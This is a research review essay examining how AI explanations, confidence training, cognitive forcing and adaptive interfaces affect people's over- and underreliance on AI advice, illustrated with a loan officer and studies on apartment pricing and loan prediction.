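Feature-based explanations didn't improve people's decisions, and they increased overreliance. Example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones and helped people and the AI together outperform either alone. Examples may give people more information for judging the AI's advice. If the officer sees that four of the five most similar past applicants defaulted, she can judge for herself whether they resemble this one. Thinking aloud may also have made participants consider the explanations more carefully than they normally would.

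However, examples don't always help people reject bad advice. The comparison of explanation styles that linked examples to a higher RAIR also linked them to a lower RSR. Examples can therefore persuade as well as inform, particularly if the reader can't see how the AI chose them.

Explanations also differ in how they affect loan decisions. In Cau and Spano's 2025 experiment, counterfactuals improved overall accuracy and increased reliance on the AI when it was right, even though people found them harder to understand. Feature contributions did not improve accuracy compared with the other conditions. An earlier pilot study of peer-to-peer lending, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that showing lay people the financial outcome the AI predicted for each choice made them rely on it more, especially when it was wrong. A precise sum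 of money may look like evidence even though a lender can't check it until the loan ends.

### Why an overconfident person may not benefit

Overconfidence could stop an explanation from working before the officer has read it. The officer in the earlier example is right 60% of the time but feels 85% sure. When she and the AI disagree, the AI is right 73% of the time, but she believes it is right only 41% of the time.

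Suppose correcting a wrong decision is worth £100 to the bank, and spending an hour with the explanation and the file, at a cost of £50, would always reveal who was right. Checking would gain the bank £73 on average, which is more than it costs, so she should do it. But she expects it to gain only £41, so she keeps her answer. If checking cost £30, she would do it, because she expects to gain £41. Explanations that are quick to check might therefore get some overconfident people to check when longer ones would not.

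If she does read the explanation, she may take it as proof that the AI has missed something. She sees "low income −8, new client −12" and notices that the list doesn't mention the applicant's long career. Sometimes the gap is real, but she and the AI usually disagree because they weighed the facts differently, and this alone doesn't show whose weights are wrong. If she is sure of her own weights, she will see every unfamiliar reason as an error. She will then reject the AI's advice when it could have taught her something, which lowers RAIR. Her RSR may rise, but only because she also rejects more bad advice.

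She may also look for flaws selectively. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people can examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. An officer who did this would overlook bad reasoning that supported her own answer. If she also searched hard for flaws whenever the AI disagreed, explanations would mostly give her reasons to keep her original answer.

Experiments have tested parts of this account separately. People who are surer of a first answer change it less often, and people check more when checking is easy or the reward is high. There is some evidence that explanations have little effect on people who overrate themselves. Highlighted phrases had no detectable effect on participants who overestimated themselves in He and colleagues' experiment, and Schaffer and colleagues' bar chart increased the use of advice only among players who reported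 the least familiarity with the game. Neither experiment established whether people skipped the explanation, misread it or found it unhelpful.

To find out, researchers could combine the methods of these studies by recording people's first answers and confidence, tracking how long they spend on the explanation and which evidence they open, and asking why they rejected the advice. Warren and colleagues tracked which documents people opened but asked about confidence only for the final decision. They found that people who trusted the AI less used the evidence more. Distrust may therefore lead people to check an AI, while people who trust it but trust themselves more may see no need to.

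That difference matters for *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which proposes giving people supporting explanations when their trust is low. The idea is that a wary reader will take the advice more seriously but still examine the reasons critically. A system that watched only for low trust would overlook an officer who thinks well of the AI and rejects its advice anyway. (An explanation might also change how sure she is of her own answer, which is a separate way of reducing underreliance.)

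### Whether explanations persuade or inform

In these experiments, people who see explanations usually follow more correct advice but rarely get better at rejecting wrong advice. The argument that explanations mainly persuade rests on this pattern. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a meta-analysis found no significant difference in performance between people who got AI advice with explanations and people who got it without. Language models add to this concern because they can write fluent reasons for almost any answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that a readable explanation can give people unjustified confidence if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its output.

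Persuasion still reduces underreliance, and it helps the officer with her batch of 100 because the AI is right in most of the cases where they disagree. If each were right in half of those cases, she would gain nothing. If the AI became less accurate, perhaps because the economy changed, the same explanations would lead her to accept more of its mistakes.

The argument that explanations can inform people relies on examples in which the reader could see whether the AI's reasoning was sound. The clearest example is a broken route through a maze. Bansal and colleagues give another from medicine, where a global explanation showed that a model treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts recognised this pattern as spurious, but they needed their medical knowledge to do so. A reader who knew nothing about asthma could have taken the same explanation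 as a sign that the model was sophisticated.

The lack of an average benefit doesn't refute this case, because many of the explanations researchers tested gave people little to check. Before using an AI's explanations, a bank could test whether they help loan officers spot wrong predictions. It could show the officers explanations for old applications, hide the outcomes and ask which predictions had been right. If the explanations didn't help the officers answer correctly, any effect on what they accept would probably come from persuasion.

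## Explanations that lower unwarranted self-confidence

An explanation can also change how much the loan officer trusts her own judgment. Suppose she has never cared whether an applicant is new to the bank. Before she starts a batch of applications, she sees a plot showing that being new lowers the AI's predictions a lot. She may decide that the AI is wrong, but she may also wonder whether she has been misjudging new applicants. If she has, the doubt would help by leading her to hand more of them to an AI that judges them better.

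In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations can reduce overconfidence in this way.

### How a different logic could cause self-doubt

The argument builds on the indirect cues that people use to judge their own answers. People who read how an AI works compare its reasoning with their own. If the two match, the explanation is easy to follow. That ease feels like a sign that they are on the right track, so their confidence should rise. If the AI gives weight to something they had ignored, they are surprised and may suspect a gap in their own approach. Their confidence should then fall, which should lead them to delegate more to the AI.

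The officer could become less sure that she judges new loan applicants correctly without changing how she judges them or how accurate she thinks the AI is.

But her surprise shows only that she and the AI disagree, and either could be wrong. If the AI has learned an accidental pattern, as von Zahn and colleagues acknowledge, its explanations could lower people's justified confidence. Even a sound explanation could harm people who are already underconfident by making them doubt themselves more.

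### Pricing apartments

In the first experiment, each of the 149 estate agents priced four apartments from eight facts, such as living space and year of construction. A price counted as correct if it was within 10% of the listing price, and the ten agents with the most correct prices won €50 each. All agents saw the AI's predictions for three example apartments, but not the real prices or how accurate the AI was.

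A randomly chosen group also saw global plots of the AI's logic and a breakdown of the three example predictions. All agents then estimated how often they and the AI would be right, and chose which apartments to delegate.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' expected accuracy | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Agents' actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overconfidence | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |
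| Expected accuracy of the AI | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments they kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Average error on all apartments | €335,426 | €183,929 |

About three-quarters of the drop in overconfidence came from lower confidence. The rest came from a small difference in accuracy that could be due to chance. The agents' expectations of the AI did not change significantly either, so von Zahn and colleagues conclude that the agents had reassessed themselves.

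However, the agents may also have compared themselves with the AI when they decided whether to delegate. On average, agents without explanations expected the AI to beat them by about 10 points, and those with explanations expected a gap of 25. The larger gap alone would lead someone who makes this comparison to delegate more.

Other evidence suggests that people's beliefs about the AI matter more than their self-confidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people chose whether to accept an AI's output when checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. Their choices depended mainly on how accurate they thought the AI was. Self-confidence had a smaller effect. Among people with the same beliefs about the AI, those with more confidence in themselves relied on it less.

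The agents' average error fell by 45%, but some of that would have happened even if they had delegated the extra apartments at random. At the first group's error rates, moving 13 apartments in every 100 from the agents to the AI would cut the average error by about €45,000, less than a third of the actual fall. The rest may have come from agents choosing better which apartments to delegate. Luck may also have contributed, because the researchers drew each agent's apartments at random and a few expensive ones can dominate an average in euros.

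Underreliance remained severe even with explanations. The AI alone had an average error of €113,524, so the agents would have done better to delegate every estimate to it. Using the closer of the agent's and the AI's estimates for each apartment would have cut the average error to €92,450.

### Predicting loan repayment

The estate agents were so overconfident that almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved their calibration. A more demanding test is whether explanations improve resolution by lowering confidence most in the cases people get wrong.

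The second experiment tested this with finance and insurance workers. The researchers recruited 200 and analysed 152 after excluding inattentive participants. Each participant decided whether to delegate each of 30 loans, half of which had ended in default. For 25 of the loans, they saw six facts first, such as the borrower's income and job title. They also rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI for each loan.

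Explanations cut average overconfidence from 11.8 to 4.2 points and raised delegation from 53.5% to 59.1%. Overall accuracy, including the delegated loans, rose from 63.2% to 66%. Participants expected the AI to be about 69% accurate overall with or without explanations.

To measure resolution, the researchers used the results of an earlier group who had predicted repayment without AI. They classed a loan as easier if at least 70% of that group had predicted its outcome correctly.

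| | Harder loans | Easier loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the earlier group | 46.2% | 80.5% |
| Confidence without explanations | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Confidence with explanations | 61.0% | 66.2% |
| Error in confidence without explanations | 21.3 points too high | 10.7 points too low |
| Error in confidence with explanations | 14.8 points too high | 14.3 points too low |

Confidence fell nearly twice as much on the harder loans as on the easier ones, so resolution improved. It was still poor, because participants were only 5 points more confident about the easier loans, although people's accuracy on them was 34 points higher. People were already underconfident about the easier loans, and explanations made them more so.

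Such a correction could lead people to delegate loan decisions they would have made correctly themselves. But delegation rose significantly only on the harder loans, so the experiment doesn't show that this happened.

The choice of loans also made self-doubt unusually useful. The researchers deliberately included loans that people tended to misjudge, and the earlier group did slightly worse than chance on the harder ones. If the batch had included more applicants whom the officer judges well, the same loss of confidence would have helped less and been more likely to lead to needless delegation.

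### How much of the effect comes from better calibration

The researchers estimated that better calibration accounted for 23% of the estate agents' extra delegation, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 38%. Explanations also raised agents' trust in the AI by almost a point on a seven-point scale, and this accounted for 31.4% of the extra delegation. The two shares may overlap, but trust seems to have mattered at least as much as calibration. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion, which rules out increased trust as an alternative explanation. That conclusion is better supported for the quality of delegation, because higher trust did not explain why agents got better at choosing which apartments to delegate.

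In the loan experiment, changes in confidence accounted for about 104% of the extra delegation and 57% of the gain in accuracy. The first share is above 100% because the estimated effect of confidence was slightly larger than the total increase in delegation, while the estimated effect of everything else was a slight decrease.

The timing of the confidence questions may explain why this share is so much higher than the estate agents' 23%. The agents stated their confidence once, for the whole task, while the loan participants stated it for each loan during the delegation stage. Someone who had already decided to delegate a loan might report low confidence to match that decision.

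Both estimates are weakened because the researchers randomised explanations, not confidence. They had to rely on a statistical model to separate the effect of confidence from everything else that explanations changed, and they acknowledge that the exact role of overconfidence remains unclear.

The measure of calibration may also inflate the researchers' estimate that better calibration accounts for 38% of the fall in agents' errors on the apartments they kept. The measure is confidence minus accuracy, so an agent who prices apartments well tends to have both a better calibration score and smaller errors, even if her confidence is the same as everyone else's.

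### Whether people learned to make better predictions

Explanations might have reduced errors by teaching agents how to price apartments. To test this, the researchers had each agent decide whether to delegate one of the four apartments before seeing any facts about it. She couldn't tell whether that apartment would be hard to price, so knowing her own limits couldn't help her decide. But if explanations had improved her pricing, her errors on that apartment should also have decreased.

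When agents had seen the facts before deciding, explanations reduced the average error on the apartments they kept by about €174,000, but explanations made almost no difference when agents had decided without seeing the facts.

The test is clever, but it includes only about 77 apartments that agents chose blind to keep. The published p-value implies a margin of error of roughly €160,000 in either direction, so learning could have reduced errors by almost as much as the effect the researchers wanted to explain. Explanations didn't change how agents weighed the facts in their own prices, which is better evidence against learning. The loan experiment found no sign of learning either.

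One of these checks also raises doubts about the proposed mechanism. Explanations did not change agents' beliefs about how the AI weighed the facts or help them guess its predictions. If agents hadn't learned how the AI weighed the facts, it's unclear how they could have noticed that it weighed them differently than they did.

A vague sense of surprise may have been enough to make agents delegate more, or the plots may have made pricing look complicated. Delegation rose most for apartments in Munich (by 37 percentage points) and Berlin (by 31), where the plots showed that location had large and variable effects on the AI's predictions. The researchers suggest that agents may have taken this as a sign of complexity, which they could do without disagreeing with the AI about anything.

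### Whether disagreement causes the doubt

The main evidence about disagreement comes from a question in the loan experiment. After the introduction, which included explanations for one group, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the AI's approach was similar to their own. The researchers split the explanation group into people who answered 6 or 7 and people who answered 5 or less, and compared each part with everyone who had seen no explanations. People who gave the lower ratings were much less confident than those who had seen no explanations, while people who gave the higher ratings were about as confident.

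The working-paper version of *Knowing (Not) to Know* concluded that the effects occur "only" when the AI's logic differs from people's own, but the published version changed this to "primarily". Even the weaker claim is doubtful, because participants gave their ratings after seeing the explanations. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) warns that splitting a sample by something the experiment could have changed can distort the results.

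In an invented example, half of the participants would expect to get 75% of loans right without explanations, and the other half would expect 55%. The more confident half tend to think the AI reasons as they do. Explanations lower everyone's confidence by 10 percentage points, whatever they think of the AI's reasoning.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Compared with everyone who saw no explanations (average 65%) |
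|---|---|---|---|
| People who find the AI similar | 75% | 65% | No change |
| People who find it different | 55% | 45% | 20 points lower |

Disagreement appears to cause the whole effect here, although it had no influence. The researchers could check for this by also splitting the people who saw no explanations, since they answered the same question. But that check would be incomplete, because explanations may have changed people's ratings. Someone who had just lost confidence might conclude that the AI's approach differed from hers.

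The lower-rating group also included people who answered 5, which is on the "agree" side of the scale. The median rating was 5 with or without explanations, so many of the people the researchers classed as seeing a conflict may not have seen one.

von Zahn and colleagues avoided asking the question before the explanations as well because it might have influenced later answers. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, analyse this dilemma and a possible compromise, which is to choose at random who answers before and who answers after. Their example is a Kenyan survey experiment that tested whether voters who felt insecure about their land responded more to politicians' appeals about land. Comparing the two orders helps researchers estimate how large the biases could be, but they still need further assumptions to draw firm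 conclusions.

### Explanations that strengthen existing beliefs

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) found in two earlier studies that explanations can also make people cling to what they already believe. All three researchers later worked on *Knowing (Not) to Know*.

In the first study, 607 lay people decided whether to invest with borrowers, given ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. Participants who invested doubled their money if the borrower repaid and lost it otherwise. They first decided alone, then with an AI's predictions, and then alone again. One group also saw how much each trait had contributed to each prediction.

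Participants were already wary of very competitive borrowers, and the explanations showed that the AI also counted competitiveness against a borrower. People then gave the trait too much weight. The AI still predicted that some of the most competitive borrowers would repay, because their other traits outweighed their competitiveness. People who saw explanations rejected 46.5% of these predictions, compared with 21.2% among people who saw only the predictions. Their decisions were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the predictions-only group.

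Explanations caused underreliance by giving people a reason to overrule good advice. Across all borrowers, accuracy was 57.5% with explanations and 63.1% without. The most competitive borrowers had in fact repaid about as often as the rest.

The explanations also contradicted one of the participants' beliefs. Participants initially gave the most weight to how agreeable a borrower was, but this trait hardly affected the AI's predictions. They gave it less weight while they could see the explanations, then went back to their original weighting once the AI was gone.

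In the second study, 153 property professionals estimated how much features such as a balcony raised or lowered an apartment's price, and rated their confidence in each estimate. Some then saw an AI's predictions with explanations. Bauer and colleagues measured how strongly the explanations influenced the professionals' later estimates, where 0 means no influence and 1 means that people adopted the explanation completely.

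| Confidence in the first estimate | Explanation contradicted it | Explanation confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Higher | 0.15 | 0.45 |

An explanation counted as confirming if it matched the professional's belief about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. Confident professionals learned as much as others from confirming explanations but much less from contradictory ones. If this holds more widely, the people who most need to doubt themselves may be the least likely to do so. However, the statistical uncertainty is large enough that the difference between more and less confident professionals could be due to chance.

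### Global and local explanations

The two papers measured different things, so both could be right. An estate agent could keep believing that a balcony adds €500 per square metre while becoming less sure that she can price a whole apartment. But the papers have opposite implications for a bank that wants to reduce overconfidence. Both groups of researchers suggest that the kind of explanation could matter.

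Bauer and colleagues used local explanations, which people can read selectively. Suppose an officer thinks that being new to the bank is irrelevant. Over 20 applications, she sees "new client" lower the AI's prediction by between 2 and 20 points. She may remember only the cases where it took off 2 points. A global plot would show her the overall pattern at once, which is harder to dismiss, but she could still study only the plots she agrees with.

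von Zahn and colleagues add that local explanations may strengthen people's beliefs by repeatedly confirming them and so raising their confidence. Their own results give this little support, because people who thought the AI reasoned as they did became hardly any more confident after seeing explanations. But they saw the explanations only once, before the task, so the experiment didn't test the effect of repetition.

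The papers also differ in other ways that could explain the results:

| | *Knowing (Not) to Know* | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Mainly global, before the task | Local, with each prediction |
| The AI's predictions | Hidden until the end | Visible for each case |
| What people decided | Whether to delegate | The final answer |
| Main outcome | Confidence and delegation | Beliefs about which facts matter |

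Seeing the AI's predictions may be especially important. An officer can use an explanation to argue against a particular answer only if she has seen that answer, not just the AI's general logic.

Other experiments have not found that local explanations lower confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants saw the AI's answer to a visual puzzle and then an explanation of it. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while the change in accuracy, from 49.8% to 48.8%, could be due to chance. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations had no detectable effect on confidence.

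Both experiments measured people's confidence in decisions they had made with the AI's help. That confidence can rise because people have come to trust the AI's answer, so it isn't the same as the officer's confidence in her unaided judgment.

### Testing scope and disagreement separately

To find out what causes self-doubt, researchers would have to vary the scope of an explanation and its disagreement with the reader independently. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* shows one way to vary disagreement. The researchers measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them advice on everyday dilemmas that matched the decision their values favoured, the reasons behind that decision, or both.

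When choosing whom to consult, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). The experiment concerned values rather than skill, but it suggests that people may avoid an AI that reasons differently instead of doubting themselves.

Researchers could first ask loan officers to judge some applications alone, state their confidence and rate how much each fact matters. They could then train two equally accurate models that rely on different facts, and randomly assign each officer either the model whose reasoning is closer to hers or the one whose reasoning is further from it. Officers would never have to rate how similar the AI was to them, so the explanations couldn't affect the measure of disagreement.

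Half of the officers with each model would see global explanations, and the other half local explanations of past applications. A further group would see no explanations. The researchers would otherwise treat all the officers the same. They would hide the AI's confidence because *As Confidence Aligns* found that people's self-confidence can stay close to the AI's even after they stop working with it, which would make the results harder to interpret. Officers would then state their confidence in judging new applications before seeing any advice on them.

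If scope explains the difference between the two papers, global explanations should lower confidence more than local explanations of the same model. If disagreement causes the doubt, the model that differs more from an officer's reasoning should lower her confidence more. If the doubt arises only because the plots make the task look complicated, the two models should lower her confidence about equally.

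The officers could then make an initial decision on each new application, see the AI's advice and make a final decision. This would show whether lower confidence raises RAIR and whether it also lowers RSR. The delegation experiments can't show either effect because participants never saw advice that contradicted their own answer.

Another group of officers could see explanations of a model with a known flaw, such as penalising new clients for no good reason. If their confidence fell just as much, the explanations would be making people doubt themselves whether or not the doubt was warranted.

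## Changing the way the decision is made

A bank can also reduce underreliance without changing the AI's explanations. It can train the loan officer to judge her own accuracy, make her think before she sees the advice, or decide case by case how to present it. Researchers built most of these designs to stop people from accepting wrong advice, and few researchers measured whether people also rejected more correct advice.

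### Training people to judge their own answers

He and colleagues' tutorial tried to correct people's estimates of their total score, but the officer's confidence in each answer matters more when she decides whether to take advice. Ma and colleagues compared three ways of improving this kind of confidence in their second study, in which 241 people predicted strangers' incomes without AI. Each method applied to 20 profiles:

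- **Considering the opposite.** Before rating their confidence, participants named the facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they could be wrong.
- **Betting.** Participants could stake up to ten coins on each prediction. They started with 200 coins, worth $1.
- **Feedback.** Participants first practised on 20 other profiles. After each one they saw the correct answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither. A chart then compared their confidence with their accuracy. They got no feedback during the main task.

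All three groups predicted more accurately than a control group. Considering the opposite and receiving feedback also reduced calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but betting did not. No method significantly reduced the share of answers on which people were overconfident.

Participants found considering the opposite more mentally demanding and more complex than the other conditions. The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and opposite groups rated theirs. People who need such training may therefore see little reason to ask for it.

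Ma and colleagues suggest that losing coins may not have motivated people enough. The betting rules also gave them no reason to work out how sure they were, because staking ten coins gains the most on average whether someone is 60% or 95% sure. At 60%, staking ten gains two coins on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), while staking five gains only one. A penalty based on the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome would give people a reason to report their confidence honestly.

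### Feedback before working with an AI

In their third study, Ma and colleagues tested feedback with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. Of the 117 participants, 57 started with a feedback session and 60 did not. Everyone then gave an initial answer, saw the AI's advice and gave a final answer.

The feedback group underrelied significantly less, and its overreliance did not change significantly. But the group also gave better first answers. It was right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, more often than the AI, so the result may not be as ideal for a bank with overconfident staff as it looks.

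As in the first study, the measure of underreliance falls when first answers improve, even if people treat advice exactly as before. Suppose two groups switch in 27% of disagreements, as the feedback group did, and their errors are independent of the AI's:

| First answers right | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22% | 49% |
| 78% | 16% | 43% |

Underreliance is six points lower in the second group, though both groups respond to disagreement in the same way. In the actual study, the feedback group did not switch significantly more or less often than the other group, and it was not significantly more accurate when people and the AI initially disagreed. Much of the fall in underreliance may therefore have happened because people got better at predicting incomes. The feedback group had seen 20 extra profiles with the correct answers, so a fairer control group would have seen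 the same profiles and answers without the comments on confidence.

Feedback did make people more likely, when they disagreed with the AI, to go with the more confident judgment, whether it was their own or the AI's. This reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but increased them when the AI's confidence was misleading.

In most of the misleading cases, the AI was probably right but reported low confidence, as it often did in the first study. A policy of following whichever is more confident, the person or the AI, will lead people to reject such advice, but it is still sensible if both confidence figures are accurate.

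Feedback can also improve calibration without improving resolution. Carla, the hypothetical officer who is 90% sure of every answer, might become like Ana, who is well calibrated but takes the AI's advice every time. Carla's results would improve, but she would accept all of the AI's mistakes. Global explanations carry a similar risk when they lower confidence on easy cases as well as hard ones.

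### Making people think before they accept advice

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a deliberate pause to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with AI advice. One showed the advice only if people clicked a button, another made them give their own answer first, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

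The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and had to replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. Its suggestions were wrong for a quarter of the meals because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, a mistake participants could catch by looking at the photograph.

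The table compares the forcing designs with two ordinary designs that showed the advice and explanation at once. The last row is calculated from the other published figures. For the ordinary designs, for example, 0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 8% gives the overall 56%.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
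| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found it when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance on this measure, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The last row suggests that people also missed about five percentage points more of the AI's right answers. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this smaller loss cancelled most of the gain from reduced overreliance. The calculation uses rounded averages and nobody tested the difference for significance, so the rise in underreliance is likely but not proven.

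The effect was also weaker for the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement. Acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Among those who scored high on a questionnaire about this trait, acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among low scorers it fell from 50% to 37%, but that drop was not statistically significant. The high scorers also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, so a bank that introduced such a design might meet resistance from the staff it helped most.

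Miller also warns about forcing experts to reason slowly, citing a gastroenterology study in which intuitive diagnosis was more accurate than reasoning step by step through hypotheses. An experienced officer's quick impression may likewise be the most useful thing she adds to the AI's prediction.

A gentler option is to show the advice immediately but give people longer to consider it. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* that extra time made people less likely to anchor on the AI's answer. They then designed a schedule that set the time for each decision based on the AI's confidence. This schedule led people to depart from the AI's answer more often when it was unsure and wrong, but overall performance was about the same as with other schedules.

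### Whether to answer before seeing the advice

Giving a first answer protects the officer from anchoring on the AI's answer, but it may make her anchor on her own. Both errors fit a model by Rastogi and colleagues, which weights evidence much as Agarwal and colleagues' model of radiologists did, but with odds instead of log-odds. In simplified form,

odds of repayment = (odds from her reading of the file)^a × (odds from the AI's advice)^b

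The correct weights are again 1. Anchoring on the AI means that b is above 1. A first answer that she feels bound to defend could push a above 1 instead. The table shows two applicants whom she expects to repay and the AI expects to default:

| Her reading | The AI's advice | Correct weights | b = 1.5 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 for repayment | 3 to 1 for default | 57%, keep | 43%, switch | 73%, keep |
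| 3 to 1 for repayment | 4 to 1 for default | 43%, switch | 27%, switch | 57%, keep |

If she anchors on the AI's answer, she wrongly gives up her own about the first applicant, and if she anchors on her own, she wrongly keeps it for the second. Answering before she sees the AI's answer would then replace the first error with the second, which would help the bank only if the first error was more common.

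*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern. The experiment asked participants to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Of the 300 people recruited, 298 completed the study. Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction straight away, and the other half made their own prediction first. Within each half, some also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. The AI was simulated and gave wrong predictions for four students.

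Answering first multiplied people's odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction by about 1.6, and explanations did not significantly change this effect. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to a second opinion.

The kind of mistake the AI made may explain why the result differs from Buçinca and colleagues' result. In their study, a participant who had studied a photograph of a meal could see the potatoes the AI had missed. Spillner and colleagues chose the AI's mistakes at random, so careful thought about a student's grades might not have exposed them. Their participants also had no financial reason to be accurate. There were only four wrong predictions, so a few unusual students could have strongly influenced the result.

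Earlier studies don't settle whether people use an AI's advice better when they answer first. Spillner and colleagues describe one in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less. In another, people performed better when they answered first than when they saw the AI's advice and an explanation at once, but this may only be because they followed the AI more often and it was more accurate than they were.

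There is also little evidence that answering first increases underreliance. Spillner and colleagues did not report underreliance, but people who answered first agreed with the AI slightly more often across all 15 students. The AI was right about 11 of the 15, so a large rise in rejected good advice is unlikely. However, Yaniv's experiment with calorie estimates found that people used other people's advice better when they could not form an estimate of their own. The calculated loss in the meal experiment also suggests that answering first makes people use advice less well, though it combines all three forcing designs.

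A direct test would give the same cases to three groups: one without AI, one that sees the advice before answering, and one that answers before seeing the advice. Researchers would then report errors separately for right and wrong advice. They could also ask some people to think about each case before seeing the advice, but not record an answer, to test whether any harm comes from forming an opinion or from committing to it.

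### Adapting to who is likelier to be right

Changing the order for every case treats the officer as equally good at all of them. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, instead estimated who was likelier to be right about each case and changed the interface to match. They didn't ask people how confident they were, because a small preliminary study had found that people's confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Their system estimated each person's accuracy in four steps:

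1. The person predicted 20 strangers' incomes without help.
2. An algorithm turned those predictions into simple rules, such as "if she has a degree and works over 40 hours, predict a high income".
3. The person corrected any rules that didn't match how she decided.
4. For each new profile, the system found the ten most similar past profiles with known incomes and calculated how many the rules would have got right.

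Closer matches counted for more. The estimate was the average, over the ten profiles, of

w × (1 if the rules were right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5, where w = 2 / (2 + distance)

If the rules got eight of the ten right and all ten were identical to the new profile, the estimate would be 80%. If all ten were at a distance of 2, w would be 0.5 and the estimate would be 65%, closer to 50% because the evidence is less relevant.

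In a test with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted about 81% of their later decisions. When only the person or only the AI was right, the system identified which was right in 76% of cases. The usual method, which relies on the AI whenever its confidence passes a fixed threshold, did so in 67%.

Ma and colleagues then tried three ways of using the estimates in an experiment with 289 people and an AI that was right 70% of the time:

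- **Direct display** showed two gauges, one for the person's chance of being right and one for the AI's.
- **Adaptive order** asked for the person's answer first if she was likelier to be right, and showed the AI's answer first if the AI was.
- **Adaptive recommendation** always showed an explanation, but hid the AI's answer when the person was likelier to be right.

| What people saw | Final accuracy |
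|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct display | 75.8% |
| Adaptive order | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | 75.4% |

Only the adaptive order made people significantly more accurate than showing them the AI's confidence did. The gains came mainly from people accepting wrong advice less often. Agreement with right advice did not change significantly, but it had little room to rise, since people without AI already gave the right answer in 80% of those cases. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether these designs would help an officer who often rejects advice she needs.

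Hiding the recommendation caused some underreliance. When the AI was right but had low confidence, people with the adaptive recommendation did worse than people who saw the AI's answer and confidence. They often could not see the correct answer. Ma and colleagues also suspect that people got used to deciding alone and kept doing so when the AI's advice reappeared.

The direct display was also vulnerable to overconfidence. In written comments, 15 of its 59 users said they ignored the estimates, in some cases because they trusted themselves more. Six consulted them only when unsure. One of these explained, "I would not consider it when I felt I was totally correct". An overconfident officer would feel that way in many cases where she was wrong, and so would ignore the estimates in those cases.

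### The objection to steering people

The adaptive order shows the AI's answer first when the AI is more likely to be right, deliberately using people's tendency to anchor on what they see first. In their later work on feedback, Ma and colleagues themselves criticised this approach, arguing that nudging people through the interface could compromise their autonomy. They presented training as a way to avoid this problem.

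The objection matters most when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the system rates the officer as a poor judge of self-employed applicants, although she has recently learned to read their accounts. It will show her the AI's answer just when she should rely on her own judgment. If she follows it, she is responsible for a decision that the software pushed her towards, and she can't challenge an estimate she has never seen.

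A defender could reply that no neutral order exists. A bank that always shows the advice first also pushes its staff towards the AI, even when they know better. This is a good reason to choose the order carefully, but it doesn't justify hiding from staff why the bank chose it. The bank could tell officers how the system sets the order, let them see the estimate and allow them to open the advice at any time. Some of the benefit might disappear, since a quarter of the people who saw their estimates ignored them. The bank would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for openness.

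### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller proposes that AI systems stop giving people an answer to accept or reject. He asks readers to imagine two wise friends. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it, which Miller thinks is how most explainable AI works. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it, an approach Miller calls evaluative AI. When he described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

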